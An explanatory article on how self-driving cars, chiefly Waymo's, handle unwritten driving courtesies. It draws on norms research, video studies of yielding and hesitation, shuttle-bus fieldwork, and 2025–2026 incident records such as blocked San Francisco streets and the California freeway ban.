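# How self-driving cars learn the unwritten courtesies of human drivers

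## What counts as legal but inconsiderate driving

A self-driving car can stay within the law and still be a nuisance if it ignores what human drivers expect of one another. They expect others to let a car in from a closing lane, to keep out of a junction they cannot clear, and to go promptly when it is their turn. Engineers can look up the traffic code, but these other expectations are mostly unwritten and differ from place to place. Self-driving cars already share ordinary streets with human drivers. Waymo, the leading company in the field, started in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). By February 2026 it had 3,000 vehicles and was giving over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

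Suppose two lanes of a city street narrow to one beside a building site, and a driverless taxi is in the lane that ends. Traffic in the open lane is crawling at 15 km/h, with roughly two seconds, or 8 metres, between cars. The taxi's software requires a gap of at least three seconds. The taxi signals, rolls to the end of its lane and stops. A driver in the open lane slows to make room. The taxi creeps forward, but the gap is still too short, so it stops again. The driver gives up and closes the space. Six cars are now waiting behind the taxi, and none can move until a lorry driver leaves a long enough gap.

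The taxi has broken no rule. It signalled, gave way to traffic in the open lane and hit nobody. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same case to show that the law forbids a collision during a lane change in congested traffic but does not describe how drivers should cooperate or compete to open a gap. If the taxi's threshold were set to one second, it would instead nose in and force someone to brake. Waymo's cars now do most of their merging on city streets. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that California regulators banned them from the state's freeways in November 2026 and that the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide.

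### Courtesy norms, and what they are not

A courtesy norm is drivers' expectation of considerate behaviour that the traffic code does not require or leaves vague. Examples include letting a taxi in and taking a gap once another driver has offered it.

A driving courtesy differs from a law in who can enforce it. In *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021) sort the rules of the road into four layers: physics (what drivers can do), law (what they must do), official advice (what they should do) and social norms (what they tend to do). Letting someone join a stream of traffic when you have right of way belongs to the last layer, and they warn against treating it as a law. The layers overlap. In the British Highway Code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice, but a court can count a breach of the advice against a driver. The transport minister who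 introduced the first edition in 1931 called it "a code of good manners", so some of these courtesies have long been in print in Britain.

Habits are harder to tell apart from norms, because the two can look the same from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does, but nobody does because others do. For social norms, it follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who holds that people prefer to comply if they believe that enough others comply and that enough others expect them to, perhaps with a penalty for refusing. On the road, the penalty is usually a honk. A social norm also differs from a convention such as keeping to one side of the road, which is in each driver's immediate interest once everyone else does it. Letting a stranger in takes a few seconds and brings nothing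 back, so there is always some temptation to leave it to the next driver. Machines that learn from traffic may have a recording of a thousand drivers braking early at a junction, but it does not show whether those drivers felt they owed it to anyone.

A safety margin, finally, is a distance or time that keeps the risk of a crash low. Engineers can often write it as an inequality. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) gives the example *d* ≥ *d*<sub>min</sub>, where *d* is the distance to the vehicle ahead and *d*<sub>min</sub> is the least the system will allow. The taxi at the merge caused trouble by keeping its margin perfectly. Crash statistics don't measure courtesy either. Waymo (2026) reported that over more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries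 than human drivers had in the same areas. That is a strong safety record, but it would not change if a car blocked a lane for five minutes without being hit.

### Drivership: what drivers expect of one another

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt by a developer to define good driving, beyond safe driving. Four of its seven main authors work at Waymo. It defines "Drivership" as the match between a driver's behavior and society's expectations, whether the driver is a human or a computer. It distinguishes three kinds of expectation, the first two of which come from Bicchieri.

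An empirical expectation is a belief about what drivers will do, built up from experience. Most people expect that other drivers will speed.

A normative expectation is a belief about what drivers ought to do. For example, both drivers ought to pull over to the shoulder after a minor collision on a freeway, even if experience has taught one of them to expect the other to drive off, which is the paper's empirical expectation.

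A furtherance expectation is a belief about what drivers could do to improve the road system. After that same collision, if both cars still run and there is an exit nearby, the drivers could leave the freeway before stopping, which causes less congestion and lowers the chance of a second crash. Few drivers would think of doing this, but the authors see it as already becoming something people ought to do.

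Fraade-Blanar and colleagues define good driving by normative expectations, or what people think drivers should do, within the limits of what is physically and technically feasible. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* presents the same standard to a general audience and names "courteous driving" as part of it. This standard is sensible because a developer who used empirical expectations, or what people think drivers will do, could defend any bad behaviour that was common enough.

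Drivers must share an expectation about how to behave before a car can meet it. The paper acknowledges that there is no settled view on some questions, such as hands-free phone calls, and that a lane change considered an aggressive cut-off in one region may be normal and necessary in another. Drivers also disagree about merging. Many think it rude to use a closing lane right to its end, while many others think it rude, or at least foolish, to merge earlier.

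Courtesy also ranks below safety in the scheme. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues distinguish "safety-centric" behaviour, which directly affects the chance of injury, from "socially-aware" behaviour, which does not. Driving must be safe to count as Drivership, but it need not be courteous. The two measuring tools they describe most fully are a model of how quickly an attentive, unimpaired human responds to an impending collision and a model of how much a manoeuvre surprises other road users. Both are meant to help avoid conflicts. The second might pick up some of the taxi's stopping and starting, but the paper includes no way to score a car for holding up six people.

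### Blocking, hesitation and misjudged assertiveness

Inconsiderate driving by a lawful car takes three main forms.

Blocking is stopping or waiting where others need to pass, for longer than a considerate driver would. A car that waits for its passenger in the only lane of a narrow street is blocking.

A car hesitates when it delays, or repeatedly stops and starts, when it is its turn to go or its intention should be clear. Wang and colleagues describe a car that waits a full three seconds at every stop sign, leaving other drivers wondering why it does not move. They also warn that a car wavering between yielding and going can cause traffic jams and accidents, because other drivers infer its intentions from its movement.

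Assertiveness is how readily a car takes a gap or a turn that others might also take. It is a fault only when a car shows too much or too little of it. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that Waymo has been trying to make its cars more "confidently assertive". At a merge, assertiveness affects gap acceptance, the choice to enter a space between two vehicles, which researchers usually measure by the length of the space in seconds or metres.

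One event can involve more than one of these faults. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a driverless Waymo that edged toward an opening near the patrol cars, hesitated, and dropped back into the queue after officers closed the gap. The car was too assertive and then indecisive within a few metres. This was not purely a case of discourtesy, since the police were directing the traffic, but it shows how easily a car can go from one fault to the other.

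All three can become illegal, and blocking does so soonest. Section 22400 of the California Vehicle Code, in the 2026 text of FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, forbids drivers to stop on a highway if this holds up the "normal and reasonable movement" of other vehicles, unless safety or the law requires the stop. Section 21970, in Justia's *2015 California Code* (2015), forbids stopping "unnecessarily" in a way that blocks a crosswalk. California law also requires drivers to keep clear of intersections, which many people would call good manners. Ticket Snipers' *California Vehicle Code § 22526*, a page by a firm that deals in traffic tickets, warns that drivers can be cited for getting stuck in an intersection even if the signal allowed them to enter.

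Hesitation can fall under the same section 22400, which also covers driving so slowly that it impedes traffic, though it would be odd to prosecute someone for hesitating for a few seconds at a stop sign. Driving too assertively is closer to careless driving. In Britain the offence is driving "without due care and attention", and Tennant and colleagues note that deciding what falls under it takes discretion.

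The legal tests depend on words like "reasonable", "unnecessarily" and "due care", and applying them takes much the same judgement as courtesy does. These words also make a cautious car easy to defend. The taxi's operator could argue that every second of its wait was necessary for safe operation, and by the taxi's own safety threshold that would be true.

Obeying the law sometimes blocks traffic. A car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, with a solid double line beside it, obeys the law by staying put but obstructs everyone behind it. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 specialists about a similar case, in which an automated car is behind a cyclist riding at half its speed, on a road with double yellow lines and an empty opposite lane. The specialists consistently ranked safety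 first and thought that how strictly the car should follow the law could depend on the context. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and referrals, and twelve were academics, so their answers are informed opinion and don't show what the driver behind would think. Developers have less flexibility. A California regulation that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote requires manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to comply with the whole Vehicle Code, with an exception for safety but not for courtesy.

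### How a driving system works

Following the taxi's computer through a second or so of work helps show where courtesy could enter. In the classic design, according to AI Engineer's account of a 2025 conference talk, the computer first interprets the current world, then forecasts its future states, and finally chooses the turns, acceleration and steering.

Perception turns data from cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. At the merge, the list would include a silver hatchback 9 metres back in the open lane and slowing down.

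Prediction estimates what each nearby road user will do next. A hatchback might slow to let a taxi in, or because the car in front of it has slowed. A system that cannot tell the difference will not recognise when the driver is doing the taxi a favour.

The planner then chooses the taxi's own path and speed. Manas and colleagues describe a common split into two levels, in which a behaviour planner selects a manoeuvre ("change lane to the left") and a motion planner works out the exact path. Some rules enter as hard constraints, which no path may violate. Others enter as penalties in a cost function, a formula that scores candidate paths for risk, delay, comfort and so on; the planner picks the lowest score. A simple one might be

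cost = 20 × risk + 1 × own delay + 0.1 × delay to others

with delays in seconds. The numbers are invented, but they show the mechanism. Say that merging now carries a risk score of 0.5 and costs the taxi 1 second, while waiting carries no risk and costs it 8 seconds. Without the last term, merging scores 11 and waiting scores 8, so the taxi waits. Now count other people. Waiting holds up five drivers for 8 seconds each, 40 seconds in all, which adds 4 and brings the score to 12. Merging makes the hatchback's driver lose 2 seconds, which adds 0.2 and brings the score to 11.2. The taxi goes. Nothing about the road has changed, only the weight on other people's time, and consideration has made the car bolder. It is easy to think of a courteous car as one that always gives way, but at a merge there are people behind as well as alongside.

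When a self-driving car cannot resolve a situation, it can request remote assistance from staff who advise or direct it. Waymo writes in *Advice, not control* that its system may use or reject the answers its staff give. Waymo had about 70 of these agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, roughly one for every 43 vehicles in its fleet. All seven companies in a US Senate inquiry claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office replied that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The more ordinary problem for courtesy is where the car stands while it waits for an answer.

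A newer design, often called "end-to-end", replaces the separate stages with a single neural network that takes in raw sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies using this design. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has a long head start to protect, as Axios points out, and whether such systems can be safe enough at that scale is still an open question.

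Waymo's system falls somewhere between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large learned model that interprets the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, and a separate onboard layer that checks those paths. The company once relied heavily on recordings of human driving for training. Its driverless mileage now far exceeds that material, and much of the training uses the cars' own experience and simulation, where a program called the Critic flags "suboptimal driving behavior" for correction. How much courtesy the car learns must depend a good deal on whether the Critic counts a forty-second wait at a merge as suboptimal, which Waymo's description does not specify.

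### Where each approach puts courtesy

Developers and researchers have three broad ways to make such a system considerate. They can write courtesy into the planner as a constraint, a permitted manoeuvre or a cost term whose weight an engineer sets by hand (the 0.1 above). They can keep the cost function but infer its weights from recordings of human traffic, usually by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the cost function that would best explain the recorded behaviour. Or they can use imitation learning, which trains the system to copy human drivers. Courtesy is then spread through the network's parameters along with everything else the recorded drivers did, including their rudeness. If the taxi waits too long, an engineer can find and change a hand-written weight in an afternoon, and can at least inspect an inferred one. Correcting a copied habit usually takes different examples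 and more training.

The evidence on how well any of this works comes from very different kinds of sources, each with limits. Video shows exactly what a car did and how people nearby reacted, but it rarely gives a rate because someone chose what to film and keep. Incident records include the blocked fire engine but not the forty-second wait that nobody reports. Complaints and surveys show what people mind, which may not be what happens most often. Recordings of human traffic show what drivers do, not what they think they should do. Researchers can simulate the same merge ten thousand times, but they have to guess how patient the simulated drivers should be. Experiments with volunteers can isolate a cause, though usually in calmer conditions than rush hour. Company statements and filings describe changes that nobody outside could see, and the companies choose much of what goes into them.

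## What video recordings of self-driving cars show

Outsiders rarely see how companies' self-driving cars behave on the road, so Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023), in *The Halting problem*, studied videos that enthusiasts had filmed from inside the cars and posted on YouTube. They used 18 hours of footage from 70 videos, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). The cars were Waymos and Teslas, as Choi reports in *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*.

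The researchers found that the cars had particular trouble with yielding. The cars did not reliably stop for others when they should, or recognise when someone was stopping for them. The "halting problem" in the paper's title is that a car stops and nobody nearby can tell why, or whether it is letting them go first. The phrase is presumably a pun on the computer science question of whether a program will ever stop.

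### How the researchers chose and read the clips

The three authors closely studied sequences in which somebody had to yield, instead of surveying all the footage. Two of them describe this method in more detail in *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026), a later study of cleaning robots at a European airport. That study's team divided up six hours of video, watched all of it, and picked out 40 passages in which something had gone wrong, gone unusually smoothly, or looked especially typical or odd. They then transcribed 22 shorter clips, each ten seconds to a minute long, and went through them together, movement by movement.

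The researchers chose the forty passages from six hours of video for what designers could learn from them, and they state that they did not set out to measure performance. Enthusiasts had also chosen which rides to post on YouTube. The passages therefore don't show how often the robots got into trouble.

That footage is also old. Some of it probably dates from 2021 or earlier, since Brown described work on such videos in a 2021 talk, *The halting problem*. Waymo's cars had a reputation for extreme politeness in those years. In September 2025, a startup founder followed two of them through a tunnel, saw both change lanes at once, and told The Wall Street Journal that they drove like "an aggressive, New York taxi driver". The 2023 paper therefore describes an earlier generation of software and can't be used to judge the cars of late 2026.

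### The family at the kerb

In the clip that the University of Copenhagen describes most fully, a family of four is at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, wanting to cross where there is no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car approaches and slows down.

People at a kerb usually take a driver slowing down as an offer to let them cross. The two adults decline and wave the car on. A human driver would probably raise a hand and drive past, but the car stops right beside them and stays there for 11 seconds.

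A self-driving car stands still next to a family for eleven seconds. They have already declined to cross, but the wait now seems like a second, firmer offer, so they step into the road. The car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger in the rear lowers the window and calls out, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

Each of the car's actions is defensible by itself. It is prudent to slow near pedestrians and to stop when they are close to the road, and a car cannot wait forever. The problem was the order and timing, because the car stopped after the family had asked it to go, then started again after they had taken the stop as permission to cross.

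Close reading of a clip can show how people understood a car's movements, because the evidence is their own response. In conversation analysis, the detailed study of how people respond to one another turn by turn, the principle is that an action's meaning for others shows in what they do next (Pelikan and Jung, 2023, *Designing Robot Sound-In-Interaction*). The family stepped off the kerb, so they had taken the stop as a sign to cross. Their jump back shows that they saw the restart as a threat. One clear case is enough to establish that an exchange can break down in this way. Finding out how often it does would require counting all the families the cars met at a kerb, including those who crossed without trouble and never appeared on YouTube.

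The cause is harder to tell from the clip. Brown's explanation is that the car does not understand the signals people give. Its perception software may have missed the wave, it may have registered the wave but had a rule against passing people so close to the road, or its prediction of what they would do may have kept changing. These causes would all look the same from the pavement, but each would need a different fix. Brown also told the university that the car "ends up driving into them anyway", which is an overstatement, because the family in the clip got back to the kerb in time.

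### Creeping, slowing early and holding back

Human drivers settle most of these encounters by how they move. Brown's January 2024 article *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* lists five elements: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers combine them to make and accept offers, make requests and show that they are in a hurry.

Slowing down to give way helps the other driver only if it is done early. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. If one eases off the accelerator 50 metres away, the other can see that they are being let through and keep going, and neither has to stop. If the first driver instead brakes hard at the last moment, the second has probably begun to brake too, and they then have to work out who goes first.

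A driver who creeps forward half a metre at a junction is claiming the next turn, but can still stop if someone else objects. Holding back to leave a space open ahead is a less obvious way to let someone else go. All these movements are small and come early enough for others to respond, and the response is also a signal. Brown and colleagues point out that when one person swerves a little to avoid another, the other ought to adjust in turn, and that the same movement can mean something different if it comes a second later. Researchers can vary one such movement at a time in laboratory studies of yielding, but on the street the movements are mixed together.

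*On the Road with an Autonomous Passenger Shuttle* reports video fieldwork in which drivers also used gestures, head nods and even lip-reading through their windscreens to settle who would move next. With nobody in the driver's seat to make these signals, more depends on how the car moves.

A full stop can mean "after you", but drivers also stop because they are lost, have broken down, are about to park or have seen something in the road. There are usually clues to the reason, such as a long, gentle approach or a glance at the person who is to go first. A self-driving car may stop simply because its planning software has found no path that it scores as safe enough. Stopping lets the software put off a decision, but everyone else on the street has to respond at once. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, Hannah Pelikan, who studies human-robot interaction at Linköping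 University, says that human interaction has no "time-out mode" and that stopping is not always the safe option.

Brown writes that the cars in his recordings most often responded to an unusual situation by halting in the road. They could halt for trivial reasons, such as a traffic cone slightly out of place or another driver being slow to enter a junction. Incident records show that many cars halting at once can close a street.

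Self-driving cars can also miss other drivers' signals. Choi describes another clip from the 2023 study, in which a self-driving car at an intersection had the right of way but let five cars go ahead of it. According to Brown, the other drivers had slowed to show that they would yield, but the car did not recognize what the timing of their slowing meant. Each driver presumably then gave up waiting and went.

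People also interpret a movement by its apparent purpose. *Developing Social Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, 2016) describes work at Nissan on cars that would neither impede the normal flow of traffic nor attract undue notice. It discusses a photograph of a woman in California taking a large step into the street behind a parked car. Software that treats her only as a moving object may register a possible collision. A human driver sees that she is walking around to her own car door and, in most cases, keeps going while giving her a little extra room. If a self-driving car braked hard for her, the driver behind would have to guess why.

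### The four-way stop

Many American junctions have a stop sign on every approach, and whoever arrives first goes first. When two cars arrive at nearly the same moment, human drivers work out who goes first through what Brown, who has filmed self-driving cars in the United States, calls "a kind of subtle cooperative dance".

Self-driving cars struggle with it, he told Stockholm University in early 2026. They drive up, stop, and then take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes one sets off at the same moment as another car and stops again, leaving the other driver unsure whether it is going.

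A self-driving car and a human driver could get stuck at a junction if both wait for the same length of time. Suppose the human gives the car three seconds to take its turn, decides it isn't going to, and pulls out. If the software also needs three seconds to establish that the junction is clear, both start together, then brake in response to each other. They are back where they began, but the human now has less reason to trust the car, whether it waits or moves. Two human drivers would usually get out of this quickly because one of them would creep forward or wave. A car that comes to a full stop at every sign of conflict can't resolve the situation by creeping forward.

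Stockholm University's account does not give the number of junctions or name any company, so it cannot show how common the pattern is or whose software produces it. Hesitation of this general kind still occurs. The driverless Waymo that hesitated near the patrol cars on Interstate 280 in November 2026 was running much newer software than any car in the YouTube study.

### Shuttle buses that brake for cyclists

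The most complete published figures from the Swedish fieldwork are for small electric buses in Linköping, which began running around a university campus and a nearby neighbourhood in January 2020. The buses follow a programmed route and can slow down or stop for an obstacle, but they cannot steer round it. A safety driver on board can take control.

Pelikan's *Why Autonomous Driving Is So Hard* (2021), an early paper from this fieldwork, looked at ordinary manoeuvres such as overtaking and found that the buses did not behave as cyclists expected. Pelikan and Jung then reported on 18 hours of video that Pelikan had collected over two and a half years, separate from the 18 hours in the YouTube study. Nine hours came from rides on seven occasions, with cameras on the road and inside the bus. Eight hours showed tests of warning sounds, and one hour showed campus traffic from the roadside, including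 20 minutes with no bus.

The unplanned halts typically happened when cyclists entered the zone around the bus that triggers its brakes. A human driver would have braked less hard or not at all. In a transcript from April 2020, the safety driver tells the researcher that they will see how the bus reacts to the people coming. About three seconds later, he plants his left foot and says the brake is coming. The bus slows and halts as the cyclists pass, and one of them says, "oh my god really". After a few seconds the bus moves off, and the driver says that at least it didn't slam on the brakes.

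He had expected the stop and braced himself. The cyclists had caused it, but they could not have predicted the stop from the bus's approach, because the bus kept its speed until the brakes came on.

The manufacturers adjusted the braking slightly and passengers got safety belts, but the unnecessary halts continued. To give people more warning, Pelikan and Jung tested 12 sounds in live traffic, with a researcher or safety driver triggering each one by hand. Low hums were hard to hear on the road. When the bus played "The Wheels on the Bus", cyclists steered away in good time, and several smiled or waved. When it rang a bell repeatedly in one clip, three pedestrians standing in its way moved a step or two with each burst until it could pass.

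These episodes are promising, but Pelikan and Jung do not claim that such events are common, and they did not measure whether the sounds reduced braking overall. The sounds also worked by getting people out of the way, not by making the bus drive more courteously.

### Who does the adjusting

People seem quite willing to make way for self-driving vehicles. *Stopping Aside*, a video study of pedestrians and a self-driving shuttle, describes people walking alone or in groups who step aside, stop and let the vehicle pass. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, similarly describe robots that are in effect "granted passage" through public places.

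A machine can fail to use this help. At the airport, Brown and colleagues filmed a cleaning robot heading for the small gap between the first and second people in a café queue. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him moved back, but the robot stopped and wiggled from side to side. After a second or two, one of the women made the gap even larger. The robot turned its wheel one way and then the other, then went around the queue instead, where the third person had to get out of its path.

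Something similar happened at the narrowed street, where a driver slowed to let the taxi in and the taxi did not go. Pelikan advises that a system should recognise when people are making room and accelerate quickly to use it. The comparison is limited because the airport study covered two models of cleaning robot in one building. Neither was designed for social encounters, and the study was explicitly not an evaluation of them. Walkers can also step around a stationary robot far more easily than drivers can get around a stationary car.

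In another clip, a robot halted in the same way and blocked two groups of passengers in the middle of a hall. They waited a few seconds and then walked round it. The robot then started again and moved into the path of a mother and child, and the mother pulled the child along, almost at a run, to get past. Few people would think to report such a delay. Brown and colleagues accept that these delays are brief and that public places cope with them well, but they argue that the small frustrations add up.

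## What incident records show about blocked streets

A delay of a few seconds at a kerb is over before anyone could report it, but a car that blocks a street for an hour is more likely to be recorded. Whether and where it is recorded depends on whether the car hit something and on how it got moving again.

### Who records a stopped car

The main federal record covers crashes involving automated vehicles, which companies must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The California Department of Motor Vehicles requires the same report for crashes in the state. If a self-driving taxi blocked six drivers at a merge without a collision, the incident would appear in neither record. NHTSA also receives recall reports, but companies file them only after someone has decided that there is a safety defect.

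On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted a new requirement that companies report each "vehicle immobilization". The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a driverless car stopping in an active travel lane and being unable to continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely.

Under this regulation, a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to drive or fetch it. The regulation also distinguishes a remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice. If a car blocks a lane for twenty minutes until an assistant suggests a way out, it does not count as immobilised. The same car would count if a police officer got in and drove it to the kerb. Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers, so most of the stops they resolve would go unreported.

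Companies in commercial service file these reports quarterly, while those still testing driverless cars file monthly. Fleet operators have to give the date, time and position of each stop. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets 30 September 2026 as the deadline for the first quarterly report, which covers the quarter that began on 1 July.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to create a record by issuing a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. Blocking a lane could qualify under section 22400 of the Vehicle Code, but an officer has to be there and decide that a notice is worth the effort.

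| Record | Who starts it | Does it include a car that blocks a lane, hits nothing and then drives on? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash report, also sent to California | The company | No |
| California immobilisation report | The company | No, because nobody had to drive or fetch the car |
| California notice of noncompliance | A police officer | Only if an officer sees it and considers it a violation |
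| City or fire department log | Staff at the scene | Only if it got in their way and someone wrote it up |

California's other regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses companies to carry passengers. Its robotaxi requirements apply separately, and the DMV's new rules did not change them, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Since the commission oversees the passenger service, its data would be the natural place to look for the number of rides needed to calculate any rate per ride.

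A new California law may produce better records of how long robotaxis block first responders, because someone will have to time the obstruction before a company can be fined. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the penalty applies after 30 minutes. *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 and says that local authorities can impose it.

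### San Francisco before 2026

Complaints about blocked streets in San Francisco go back to 2022, when Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides there. That June, a group of its cars blocked an intersection for a couple of hours, until employees came to move them. By August 2023, the city's fire department had recorded 55 cases of Cruise or Waymo cars getting in the way of its crews.

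On 11 August 2023, the day after the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid service, about ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach district. Cruise said a music festival had overloaded the mobile network, which delayed its contact with the cars. The company lost its state permits that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

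Waymo's first stoppage on that scale came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic signals across large parts of the city. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, and that they had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car asked remote staff to confirm that it should go. With so many signals out, the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and the cars waited in the road. Waymo also suspended its service that evening. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, oversimplifies this by writing that the cars caused gridlock because they could not get through junctions without signals.

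The cars handled dark signals successfully seven thousand times, so they had a workable rule for them. Waymo did not say how many cars stopped or how long they waited, so the figure doesn't show how bad the failures were. The power cut made the hardest kind of junction far more common. Video researchers had already seen self-driving cars hesitate at ordinary four-way stops with one or two other drivers present. During the power cut on 20 December, there were queues on every side and many of the human drivers were improvising.

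### The Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic leaving San Francisco's Presidio, where crowds had gathered to watch the fireworks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and had to be towed. One drove over a lit firework with passengers inside, but no injuries were reported. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that the cars blocked traffic "for hours".

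Less than two weeks later, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to Toks Omishakin, the state's transportation secretary. In the passages Barmann quotes, Lurie wrote that the cars had struggled as traffic and crowds grew, and that by the end of the show they "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill. He wanted the state to set rules for robotaxis at big events, though he did not ask for a ban. He also wanted Waymo to share more information with local agencies and prove in advance that its cars could "keep people moving".

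Waymo replied that it had successfully served big events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl. It promised to keep working with the city but did not explain why the cars had stopped.

It is hard to tell how much of the jam Waymo caused. The roads were already congested, and the city's transport agency apologised for the evening. Uber also wrote to the city to blame Waymo, but Uber is a competitor and had a motive to do so. Most likely, heavy traffic held up the cars, some ran out of power while they waited, and those cars then made the traffic worse. A taxi driver with a nearly empty battery would have pulled into a side street or gone home early. Running out of power has little to do with reading other people's signals, but someone has to plan for it, and nobody seems to have done so here.

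The cars that were towed away meet the DMV's definition of an immobilisation, and they stopped in the first quarter for which Waymo had to file a report with the department. Cars that stood in the same lanes for an hour and then drove off do not meet the definition, even though they held up the people behind them for that hour.

Since 1 July, companies have had to certify that emergency officials can reach remote staff within 30 seconds, and that those staff can let an official move a car or get it to move as the official directs. Companies must also direct their fleets out of a marked area within two minutes of an official's message, which is called emergency geofencing. But a company has 30 business days to give a city the information it needs to start sending these messages, so a city that asked on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August for it.

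### A parked truck and a flooded street

In November 2026, the blogger Mario Herger described a video that a Tesla driver took on Brannan Street in San Francisco (*Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, Herger 2026). He counted 23 Waymos lined up behind a van. According to Herger, the van had parked in a traffic lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from going around it.

That is thin evidence for such a striking number. Herger gives no date for the event, no duration and no reply from Waymo, and his word "apparently" shows that he inferred the cause. He also describes the Waymos as "following" the van, which is an odd word to use if the van was parked. The video does support the claim that a long line of Waymos was behind one vehicle. If Herger is right about the cause, every car in the line was obeying the law, though most human drivers would probably have checked for oncoming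 traffic and gone round.

The same video includes a Waymo at a railway crossing with a broken gate that kept opening and closing. Other drivers carefully went round both the car and the gate. The Waymo waited, then turned into a parking space. A driver can't tell from a faulty gate whether a train is coming, so the car had reason to wait, even if it looked timid. By parking, it at least got out of everyone's way.

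On 18 November a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street, beside Golden Gate Park's Panhandle. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that drivers could still use. Six months earlier, a fault had let Waymo's cars drive into deeply flooded streets in San Antonio, which led to a federal inquiry and a recall. A fix for that fault could plausibly have made the cars more likely to stop in front of water, but nothing published about Oak Street establishes that link.

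### The freeway ban and the November recall

In the events that led to the heaviest penalty, by contrast, the cars kept going when they should have stopped. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The encounter with the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 happened the next day.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as finding an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present. The DMV defines an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured, or that a severe injury will get worse, if the department waits until it has finished investigating.

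Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continued its service on ordinary streets and its freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

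Waymo's claim that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents", reported by Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, is hard to accept. The company had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. The DMV also points out, in its statement in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and it has set no date for doing so.

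On Friday 20 November, Waymo issued another recall. Hogan reports that it covers problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a police officer or city worker directs traffic by hand. The remedy is a software update, so the cars stay in service.

Only some of these incidents involve unwritten expectations. Cones, signs and barriers mark a construction closure, and a driver who enters one is breaking the law and endangering the people working there. A self-driving car that misses those markers has a problem with perception, maps or planning, which learning the courtesies of human drivers would not fix.

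A police officer's wave at a junction is harder to classify. A car that ignores it breaks the law, but the order is a gesture, so a driver has to work out whom the officer is looking at and whether the raised palm is meant for this lane or the next. Hogan asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer.

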